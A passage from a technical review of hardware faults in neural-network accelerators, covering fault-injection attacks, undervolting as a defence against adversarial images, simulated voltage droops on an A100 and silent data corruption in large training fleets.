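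An attacker without access to the power controls has a much harder task. *Neighbors From Hell* (2020) tested circuits designed to disturb a neural-network accelerator by drawing power on the same FPGA. At the accelerator's safe clock speed, even the strongest attacking circuit did not reduce its accuracy. The accelerator could also run 1.18 to 1.31 times as fast without losing accuracy. The normal safety margin was enough in that case, but a host that controls the voltage and clock can remove it.

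### Detecting faults during a calculation

Sensors on the chip can watch for sudden changes in voltage or clock speed, whether caused by software or by tampering with the board. *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring* (Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori, 2026) uses voltage measurements to detect faults while a network is running, and notes that conventional methods often miss faults in logic circuits. Razor flip-flops can detect late signals directly, as long as the delay is not too long. With either method, the alarm has to reach the customer or stop the calculation without relying on the hypervisor, which could suppress it.

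Customers can also run the same image twice and compare the labels, but this may fail if the attacker interferes with both runs. If each attempt had an independent 67.9 percent chance of producing the chosen label, both runs would agree on it 46 percent of the time. Five runs would all agree on it about 14 percent of the time, but would take five times the computation. Comparing the scores for every class would be stricter, because two attacks are less likely to produce identical scores than identical labels. Doing the second run on a machine with a different owner would be even safer, since the attacker would have to control both machines.

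Checksums take much less computation than a second run and should catch most of the large errors in matrix multiplications and convolutions. The customer's protected software has to do the final comparison on the processor, because a check on the attacked card could itself go wrong. Designs that ignore seemingly harmless errors need extra care, because *ReaLM* based its limits on random bit flips, and an attacker might find a damaging error small enough to pass. Checksums also do not cover the final choice of the highest-scoring class, which is the step Malik and colleagues attacked. The protected software can make this choice itself, since comparing a few scores takes almost no time.

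## Undervolting as protection against adversarial inputs

Lightning used timing errors to make classifiers fail, but other researchers have proposed using them to protect classifiers from adversarial inputs. These are images altered to fool a network, usually by changes too small for a person to notice.

Most attackers find the change by calculating a gradient, which shows how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly adjusts every pixel by a small amount in the direction that increases the error, keeping the total change within a set limit.

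Small errors in the arithmetic may undo an adversarial attack because the attacker tunes the image to one exact calculation. An ordinary image can usually still be classified correctly with larger errors. Noise also makes the gradient less reliable if the attacker has to calculate it on the noisy network.

### Comparing a normal run with an undervolted one

*Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) proposed two designs. The correction design runs the classifier once on an undervolted chip and accepts its answer. The detection design runs it once at nominal voltage and once undervolted, and flags the image if the two labels differ. Before use, both designs require a short round of extra training on the undervolted chip, with less than 0.6 percent of the original training data, to adapt the classifier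 to that chip's errors.

The researchers put an accelerator with 256 MAC units on an FPGA board and lowered the voltage. Between 0.660 V and 0.648 V, the control software crashed often, which they attribute to the processor and the accelerator sharing a supply, so they added random bit flips to the MAC units instead. The detection and correction rates come from a software simulation on an ordinary processor, and only the energy figures come from the undervolted board.

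Accuracy in the simulation closely matched accuracy on the FPGA, but the FPGA results in that comparison also came from injected bit flips, so the match does not show that either behaves like a chip with real timing errors. The main simulations flipped half the bits in each affected value, whereas real errors in an integer accumulator fall mostly in the high-order bits. Flipping one bit or a quarter of the bits instead changed the detection rate by at most 4 percent.

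Across ten attacks, the detection design caught an average of 90 percent of adversarial images for VGG16, which classified large photographs, and 77 percent for DenseNet, which classified small ones. The correction design restored the right label for 50 to 55 percent. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, was among the hardest attacks to detect, which is surprising if the defense works by pushing images back across a nearby boundary between classes. The easiest attacks to detect forced the image into the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

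In one test without the extra training, undervolting caught 87 to 100 percent of adversarial images, depending on the attack, but it also flagged 75 percent of clean images. With the extra training and a typical error rate, it flagged about 10 percent of clean images. Even at that rate, if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would flag more than 100 clean images for each adversarial one it caught.

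The correction design used 28 to 33 percent less energy than the unprotected classifier. The detection design used 67 to 72 percent more, because it runs the network twice.

### Averaging over the noise

An attacker can remove much of the noise by calculating the gradient several times and taking the average. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) gives the formula for networks with random weights or activations, which are the closest match to an undervolted network:

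average gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Each g is the gradient for the same image in a separate noisy run. If the errors are independent, averaging n runs divides the typical error by the square root of n. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. A single run gives the wrong direction about 37 percent of the time. An average of 10 runs is wrong about 15 percent of the time, and an average of 100 runs is almost never wrong.

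Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this method against a defense that randomly set some activations to zero while the network ran. Averaging ten gradients at each step reduced the network's accuracy to 0 percent, without changing any pixel by more than about 3 percent of its range. When they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times, accuracy was still below 10 percent.

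Attackers may not need the gradient. They can submit the same image until a random error produces the wrong label, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a classifier is right 95 percent of the time on an adversarial image, 20 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of fooling it at least once. Lucas and colleagues also tested three randomized defenses with the noise fixed in advance. Two were about as robust as before. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88 to 67 percent, but alternating between three fixed noise patterns restored it to 88 percent.

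Majumdar and colleagues reply that each chip makes its own errors, so an attacker cannot prepare for the victim's chip. They simulated attackers who practiced against random noise or against another chip. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, the defense detected 88 percent of the attacks practiced against random noise and 81 percent of those practiced against another chip. At 2 percent, it detected all of the attacks but let through only about 80 percent of clean images.

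The researchers did not test an attacker who has the victim's chip, and they do not report averaging gradients. An attacker could plausibly own the device, because they designed the defense for products like phones and cars. The attacker can treat errors that repeat as a fixed part of the network, and can average over random errors or keep trying.

Experimental results conflict on which case is more realistic. The overclocked FPGA array mostly repeated its errors, but in *SecureVolt*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh found that an undervolted Intel processor did not. When it repeated a multiplication, different bits failed, and sometimes the result was correct.

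Islam and colleagues then added random faults to simulated classifiers. At the best fault rates, accuracy under attack was 65 to 93 percent, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. However, attacks with full access to the network sometimes did less damage than one that used only its outputs. For example, a digit classifier kept about 93 percent accuracy against PGD, a full-access attack, but only 80 to 82 percent against the output-only attack.

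Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign that a defense only hides the gradient, since extra information should not make an attack weaker. The comparison is imperfect because the less informed attack could make larger changes to the image. But Islam and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the gradient. Averaging would reduce that noise, and they do not report testing an attack that uses it.

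### Making the errors only during training

Omidi and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by undervolting the chip only during training. They trained LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3 to recognize handwritten digits or small photographs on an Nvidia RTX 3090. The clock stayed at 1,980 MHz, and the nominal voltage was 1.031 V. For the undervolted versions, they used the lowest voltage at which training finished reliably, which was 0.806 V for LeNet and MobileNetV3 and 0.837 V for VGG-6.

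All the trained networks ran at nominal voltage, so each gave the same answer every time for the same image. An attacker can therefore calculate an accurate gradient in a single run, without resubmitting the image to average out noise, and any protection has to come from the weights. Omidi and colleagues suggest that small errors during training lead the network to weights that make it less sensitive to small changes in the input.

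The networks were tested against a 100-step PGD attack, with the limit on pixel changes raised until accuracy approached zero. The undervolted versions were more accurate at every limit where either version still got some images right, and the gap widened as the attack grew stronger. The same was true when both versions were trained on adversarial images, which is already one of the strongest defenses.

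The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the largest network tested. Omidi and colleagues think its many layers absorb small errors before they reach the output. If so, the method might do little for modern networks, most of which are far larger.

The study used only one attack, PGD. An attack that does not use gradients would help rule out the possibility that training had made the gradient misleading in some other way. PGD could push accuracy close to zero, which is some evidence against this, because an attack that follows a misleading gradient often stalls before that point.

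### Did undervolting cause the bit flips?

The evidence that undervolting causes errors on this card is the multiplication test from the first section. Omidi and colleagues compared results at nominal voltage with those at the lowest stable voltage, and most of the differences were in the lower bits of the mantissa.

They do not report comparing two runs at nominal voltage, which would show how many differences appear without undervolting. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), from the documentation for the software they used, warns that a graphics card may choose a different convolution method on each run, and that some methods give varying results even with the same random seed. Adding numbers in a different order, which slightly changed results in the AMD tests, also mostly affects the lower mantissa bits.

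However, many operations give identical results every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish does not cause the variation in language-model outputs. If Omidi and colleagues multiplied individual numbers without adding them up, the order of addition could not have caused the differences, which are then more likely to be real faults.

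The positions of the flipped bits do not show whether the flips came from timing errors or rounding. On the Intel processor, Islam and colleagues found no errors in the lowest eight bits of a product, which settle early. That makes flips in low mantissa bits look more like rounding. But a floating-point multiplier discards roughly the lower half of the full product, so the lowest bits it keeps come from the middle, where signals may arrive late.

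The voltages were 19 to 22 percent below nominal. Some programs on older Nvidia cards still gave correct results with reductions that large, so real faults may have been rare.

Normal rounding on this card may also change values more than many of the flips do. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), convolutions on cards of this generation read only the first 10 mantissa bits of their inputs by default. With that setting, a flip in one of the other 13 stored bits would usually disappear at the next convolution. The flip could still affect training by changing a stored weight.

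### Differences between training runs

Even a very small error can change the outcome of training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier 100 times, each time changing one randomly chosen starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. On average, two of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6 percent of test images. When they varied all the usual sources of randomness, including every starting weight, the figure was 10.7 percent.

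Omidi and colleagues gave the normal and undervolted runs the same random seeds and starting weights, so that voltage would be the only systematic difference. But a single flipped bit could change the rest of the undervolted run, much as a new seed would. The two networks could then differ in robustness by chance, even if undervolting had no general benefit.

The paper does not report the number of seeds or the variation between runs. Testing many seeds at each voltage would show whether the gain is larger than that variation. Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied by about 0.2 percentage points, but they tested only ordinary images, so their results do not show how much robustness varies.

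The undervolted version did better in all six comparisons, which covered three networks and two training methods. This is some evidence of a real effect, since the chance would be 1 in 64 if each result were an independent coin toss. A further test could add random errors of the same size in software at nominal voltage. If robustness improved by the same amount, the benefit would come from noise in general, and undervolting would be one way to produce that noise.

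### A power saving that matches the formula

Omidi and colleagues report power savings of 34 to 39 percent, but they do not describe how they measured power. Their figures are almost identical to what the V² law predicts:

| Network | Training voltage | Reported saving | Saving predicted by V² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 0.806 V | 38.8% | 38.9% |
| VGG-6 | 0.837 V | 33.9% | 34.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.806 V | 38.8% | 38.9% |

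The reported savings were probably calculated from the V² law rather than measured. LeNet and MobileNetV3 put very different loads on a graphics card, yet their savings are the same to a tenth of a percentage point. The V² law leaves out leakage power, which would fall by only about 22 percent at 0.806 V. If leakage made up a fifth of the processor's power, the total saving would be about 35 percent instead of 39, and the saving for the whole card would be smaller.

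## Voltage dips and silent errors in data-center accelerators

In the experiments so far, researchers lowered a chip's voltage or raised its clock speed on purpose. A data-center chip at its nominal voltage can also come close to timing errors when a voltage droop uses up most of its guardband. Operators of large fleets also find chips that silently compute wrong results at approved settings. Nobody has established how many of those wrong results come from timing errors.

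### How current reaches the circuits

A power delivery network carries current from voltage regulators on the circuit board through the board and the chip's package to the transistors. Each part of this route has resistance and inductance, the two causes of voltage loss in the formula for the older Nvidia cards. Capacitors along the route and on the chip store charge. When thousands of circuits start switching together, the nearest capacitors supply the extra current first, and their voltage falls until more charge arrives from further away.

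The inductance and capacitance also make the network resonate, which means that its voltage tends to swing up and down at a natural frequency. For an inductance L and a capacitance C, this frequency is

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

An inductance of 10.5 picohenries and a capacitance of 2 microfarads give a resonant frequency of about 35 MHz. Doubling the capacitance, as a larger chip might, lowers it to about 25 MHz. If the chip's power use rises and falls at the resonant frequency, each cycle adds to the voltage swing left by the one before.

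A typical network has three such frequencies, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), and each produces its own voltage droop. The fastest droop is usually the deepest, and it adds to any slower droop still under way when it starts. Resistance in the wiring and capacitors damps the swings.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, limits voltage deviations in AI racks to about 3 percent during tests with sudden load changes. That limit applies to the rack's power delivery. The package and the chip add further droops, so power-supply specifications do not determine how deep the droop inside the chip will be.

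### Language models and resonance on an A100

Jiang and colleagues tested whether language models make a chip's power use oscillate near these frequencies. They ran Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on one Nvidia A100 data-center card. The card's own readings showed power swings of 50 to 150 W. But Nvidia's software reports power only about every 25 milliseconds, which is too infrequent to detect a 35 MHz oscillation, since it completes 875,000 cycles in that time.

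To study faster changes, the researchers used simulations:

1. A simulator recorded which parts of the chip were active during each kernel.
2. A power model converted this activity into watts. It had no settings for the A100, so the researchers adjusted those of an older Nvidia chip to match measurements from the card.
3. A circuit simulator calculated the voltage at the chip from the changes in power.

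The circuit model resonated at 35 MHz and 1.5 MHz. Jiang and colleagues based its component values on earlier studies and scaled them up from a Pentium 4 desktop processor, so the real A100 may resonate at other frequencies.

In this model, a 100 W power swing at 10 kHz, far from resonance, produced droops of 45 to 80 mV. A 10 W swing at resonance (35 MHz) produced a droop of more than 105 mV within four cycles. The paper's text describes the 45 to 80 mV as an addition to the steady voltage drop caused by resistance, but its graphs suggest that all these figures include the steady drop, which was 80 mV at the start of the simulation. If so, the 10 W swing added about 25 mV and the 100 W swing moved the voltage by about 35 mV, which means each watt had about seven times as much effect at resonance.

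In simulation, the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 caused power oscillations close to the resonant frequency. Matrix multiplication in Gemma 3 caused oscillations at 4.09 MHz, probably from loops that process the matrix block by block, and at 29.14 MHz, possibly from the scheduling of individual instructions. Most oscillations in the two models were between 10 and 30 MHz and no larger than about 10 W, but some reached 40 W and lasted more than six cycles. The deepest voltage droops during matrix multiplication were 103 mV for DeepSeek-R1 and 120 mV for Gemma 3. Droops above 100 mV, or 10 percent of the assumed nominal voltage of 1 V, occurred twice per run.

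Jiang and colleagues warn that DVFS might move an oscillation onto the resonant frequency by changing the clock speed. If the 29 MHz oscillation rises in proportion to the clock, however, the A100 would have to run at about 1,690 MHz, rather than the 1,410 MHz used in the experiment, to reach the model's 35 MHz resonance. This oscillation would therefore be more dangerous if the real card resonates at a lower frequency than the model.

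Handling several requests together made power use slightly steadier. Gemma 3's average power swing was 13.1 W with one request at a time and 10.4 to 11.0 W with two to eight at a time. Longer inputs had no clear effect, probably because the software divides them into blocks of similar size.

### No observed timing errors

Only some of these results come from real hardware:

| Result | Source |
| --- | --- |
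| Power swings of 50 to 150 W | Measured on an A100, about 40 times per second |
| Oscillations at 4 and 29 MHz | Simulated chip activity and power |
| Droops of up to 120 mV with language models | Simulated circuit |
| Droops of up to 28 percent of nominal voltage | Measured in an industry laboratory on an unidentified GPU |
| Timing errors | None reported |

A 10 percent droop could cause timing errors. In the first section's example, it would lower the voltage from 0.9 V to 0.81 V, just below the chip's Vmin. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which droops of 5 to 12 percent caused errors on GPUs. But manufacturers allow for droops when they choose the nominal voltage, so a droop of this size is not proof that an A100 miscalculates.

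The 28 percent droop is harder to interpret. The delay formula and example values from the first section imply that it would make the logic about 60 percent slower while it lasted. To avoid timing errors, a chip would need a very large guardband or a way to slow or pause its work in time. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the chip or the program, or report whether the outputs were correct.

They also used a search algorithm to find programs that would cause the deepest possible droops. It varied 20 settings, such as the instruction mix and number of threads, and found programs with power swings of up to about 113 W on the real card. In simulation at 35 MHz, such programs caused droops of 100 to 250 mV. But the card measured those power swings at a much slower rate, and the real chip may not be able to switch that much power within one 35 MHz cycle, which lasts only about 40 clock ticks.

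One test on the A100 covered high frequencies by recording whether threads stayed synchronized. When the program alternated between heavy and light work at 47 MHz, soon fewer than 20 percent of the threads were synchronized. At about 1 MHz, they stayed synchronized. The researchers believe the card detected voltage droops and stalled some threads as a protective measure. This is weak evidence of droops because the test did not measure voltage, and threads can also lose synchronization for other reasons.

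Simulations of less conventional hardware show deeper droops. *ReVolt* (2026) simulates AI chips that compute inside their memory. In its worst case, the voltage drooped by 39 percent, which reduced the AI model's accuracy. The design in that case activated an entire memory array at once and had no protection against droops.

### Smoothing the load instead of raising the voltage

A larger guardband protects against droops but constantly uses extra power, even though each droop lasts only nanoseconds. Raising the voltage by 10 percent multiplies dynamic power by 1.1², or 1.21. Jiang and colleagues put the increase at about 20 percent.

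Their alternative is to stagger groups of threads slightly so that they do not all begin heavy work at the same time. The best delay is between a quarter and half of the oscillation's period. At 35 MHz, a quarter of the period is 7.1 nanoseconds, or ten clock cycles on the A100.

In simulation, staggering reduced the worst droop in ordinary matrix multiplications by about 20 percent. It reduced droops from about 100 mV to 60 mV when the chip ran several multiplications in parallel. The delays added about 0.7 percent to the running time of a large multiplication. Staggering also reduced droops in most tests of the full Gemma 3 model. The method requires access to the kernels, which some vendors' libraries do not allow.

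### Wrong results in large fleets

Operators have much better evidence of silent data corruption than of voltage droops causing timing errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centers have a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed. The industry expects 100 to 500 per million, or fewer. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, the rate Meta also reports. Across 11 of Google's computing platforms, this rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million.

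A defective chip makes errors repeatedly. Google added checks to thousands of training jobs and found that known defective accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours (45 days) for each defective chip.

By a rough calculation, about 16 of the 16,000 accelerators in a large training run would cause silent data corruption, and together they would produce a wrong output about every three days. Reported disruptions are somewhat rarer. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta blamed silent data corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Operators can count only the errors they notice, so the true numbers may be higher.

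Some of these defects cause timing errors. A marginal chip works at some combinations of voltage, frequency and temperature but fails at others that are also within its specifications. If a chip has even one unusually slow path, a voltage droop that is harmless to a healthy chip may make a signal arrive late. Google tells its cloud customers that small electrical fluctuations can cause errors in modern chips, although it attributes most errors to manufacturing defects.

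Industry accounts agree on the likely causes of silent errors but not on how much each contributes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, a promotional article about monitoring circuits, summarizes a 2025 Open Compute Project white paper by experts from Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, and lists timing violations, ageing and marginal defects among the causes. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, names defects, ageing and differences in timing between chips. For ordinary processors, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Intel and two universities that found marginal timing to be the main source.

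Google's investigations show that these explanations are hard to check. Google returns fewer than 10 percent of its defective chips to their makers for detailed analysis. The makers could not reproduce the fault in 36 percent of the returned chips. A maker's laboratory may not recreate the voltage, temperature and workload under which a marginal chip failed. Another 7 percent of the chips were damaged in transit, and about 29 percent had passed the maker's tests when new but later failed them.

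### What a permanent defect does to a GPU's results

Tung and colleagues simulated a data-center GPU at the level of its logic gates to study how defects change its output. They modeled stuck-at faults, in which one signal is permanently 0 or 1. These are not timing errors, because slowing the clock or raising the voltage would not correct them.

The simulated chip had two processor blocks, far fewer than a full GPU. The researchers ran 63 small programs on it, including additions and matrix multiplications, with one fault at a time. This took more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption, and 28,000 hung or triggered an error report.

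The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values. Of these, 50.7 percent were zero, usually because a fault in the control logic had prevented a calculation. Another 48.3 percent were valid nonzero numbers. Only 1 percent were infinities or NaN ("not a number", the code for an invalid result), which software can easily detect. These percentages count wrong values rather than faults, so they give extra weight to control faults, each of which often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of a processor block's output.

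Single-bit flips made up at most 40 percent of the ordinary wrong numbers for any part of the chip, so studies that flip one random bit at a time leave out the most common kind of corruption in this simulation. Wrong values also often recurred at regular intervals in the output, such as every 8 or 16 positions, because groups of threads share circuits.

Tung and colleagues argue that delay faults would produce similar patterns, because wrong signals travel through the same circuits whatever their cause. This is plausible for the locations of the errors but less so for the bits affected. High-order bits were the least likely to flip in their simulation, even in integers, but they fail most often in undervolted integer accumulators. They fail there because they settle last, whereas a stuck signal is wrong no matter how long the circuit has to settle.

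### Training a language model on a faulty GPU

*LLM-PRISM* applied similar faults to training. Tyagi and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults in the H100's design and collected more than 6,000 examples of how the faults changed the chip's results. They then reproduced these error patterns in software while training two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, on 16 real H100s. In each of the 7,664 runs, they injected the errors into one GPU.

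In each run, the fault had a fixed probability of appearing in any training step. A probability of 1 represented a permanent fault, while lower values represented an intermittent one, such as a path that misses its deadline only under certain conditions. The study imitates how often a timing fault might appear, but the corrupted bits come from stuck-at faults. The fault also appears at random, whereas a real timing error depends on the data and the voltage.

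Between 57 and 76 percent of runs ended with a perplexity within 1 percent of normal. For the smaller model, the outcome depended on the number format:

| Number format | Normal perplexity | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 runs crashed most often but almost never produced a damaged model without warning. A crash may be better for an operator because it leads to an investigation. In some other runs, the model got worse without producing any NaNs. Several models with nearly normal perplexity also scored lower on language tests, so checking perplexity alone would have missed some of the damage.

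Faults in up to 1 percent of training steps had no clear effect on perplexity, but faults in 5 percent or more did. The median defective accelerator in Google's fleet fails much less often, producing one wrong output every 1,100 hours, or about one in 390,000 steps if each step takes ten seconds. The worst chips fail more often, however, and even rare errors have interrupted training at Meta and Google.

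The harm also depended on which calculation contained the error. Training runs the model forward to make a prediction, then works backward to calculate gradients, which determine how each weight should change. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because the system averages those gradients across all GPUs. Errors in the forward results or in gradients passed between layers did more damage because they spread through the faulty GPU's calculations before any averaging.

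Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that the backward pass was much more sensitive to bit flips than the forward pass. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single Nvidia L40S and flipped bits in the inputs to matrix-multiplication instructions. They injected these faults intermittently and restored the original input afterward. The faults represent temporary calculation faults in general, so they resemble timing errors in duration but may affect different bits.

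Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect in their first test. Some raised the size of the gradient from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. Training software usually limits such jumps by multiplying the gradient by

limit / size of the gradient

whenever its size exceeds the limit. This prevents most of the damage, but if the size becomes infinite, the factor is zero and the whole gradient disappears. In a large cluster, a single faulty chip could then wipe out one step's work by thousands of others. Altenbernd and colleagues point out this risk but did not test a cluster.

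They also developed a check that looks for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeats the training step when it finds one. Without the check, frequent faults raised the smallest model's loss (a measure of prediction error) after 10,000 steps from 3.50 to 3.61. With it, the loss returned to 3.50. The larger models also recovered, and the check slowed training by about 1 percent.

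The test may have been easier than real conditions, because the researchers switched the fault off while a step was repeated. A real timing error might recur, as it did on the overclocked FPGA. Mitra and colleagues consider identical errors less of a problem in complex chips, whose internal state differs from one run to the next.

Amazon researchers have trained models on faulty machines instead of simulating the faults. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) and *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), they compared the results with training on healthy machines. Using real faults avoids assumptions about which bits fail, but it does not separate timing errors from other defects.

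### What operators can do

Operators who undervolt accelerators to save energy use up the margin that protects against droops and slow chips. Because Vmin varies between programs and cards, testing one program on one card cannot establish a safe voltage for a whole fleet.

Screening new machines catches only some of the defective ones. On one widely used Google server platform, a few days of testing before use found 12 percent of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Later tests found 29 percent, and investigations of crashes and other suspicious events found 49 percent. Checks within important software found the remaining 10 percent.

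Tests are more likely to expose marginal timing if they vary the voltage, frequency and temperature, but trying every combination would take too long. Chips can also test their own logic with stored patterns while in service. Mitra and colleagues cite a design for this that adds about 1 percent to area and power and reduces speed by 3 percent, and report that Amazon, Intel and Nvidia have adopted versions of the idea.

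Meta repeats its tests because some devices fail only after months of use. One system tests the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance. Another runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. A third system looks for unusual software failures concentrated on particular processor cores. Meta reports that this system outperforms the test-based methods by 41 percent.

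Any of these systems could miss a brief voltage droop on a healthy chip. Repeated testing works well for defects because a defective chip keeps failing, but a droop may cause one error and leave no fault for later tests to find. Ordinary power readings are far too slow to catch a droop, so operators need on-chip voltage or timing sensors, which only the chipmaker can build in.

Checks on results can catch an error whatever its cause, but each covers only part of the work. Looking for NaN misses most corrupted values. Checksums cover matrix multiplication, but Altenbernd and colleagues note that checksums mostly failed to find the errors on Amazon's faulty machines, probably because the faults lay in other circuits. Meta's broader method repeats randomly chosen training steps on different machines and stops training if the results disagree. This can expose faults anywhere in the calculation,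 but it requires extra hardware, data transfers and substantial changes to the training software.
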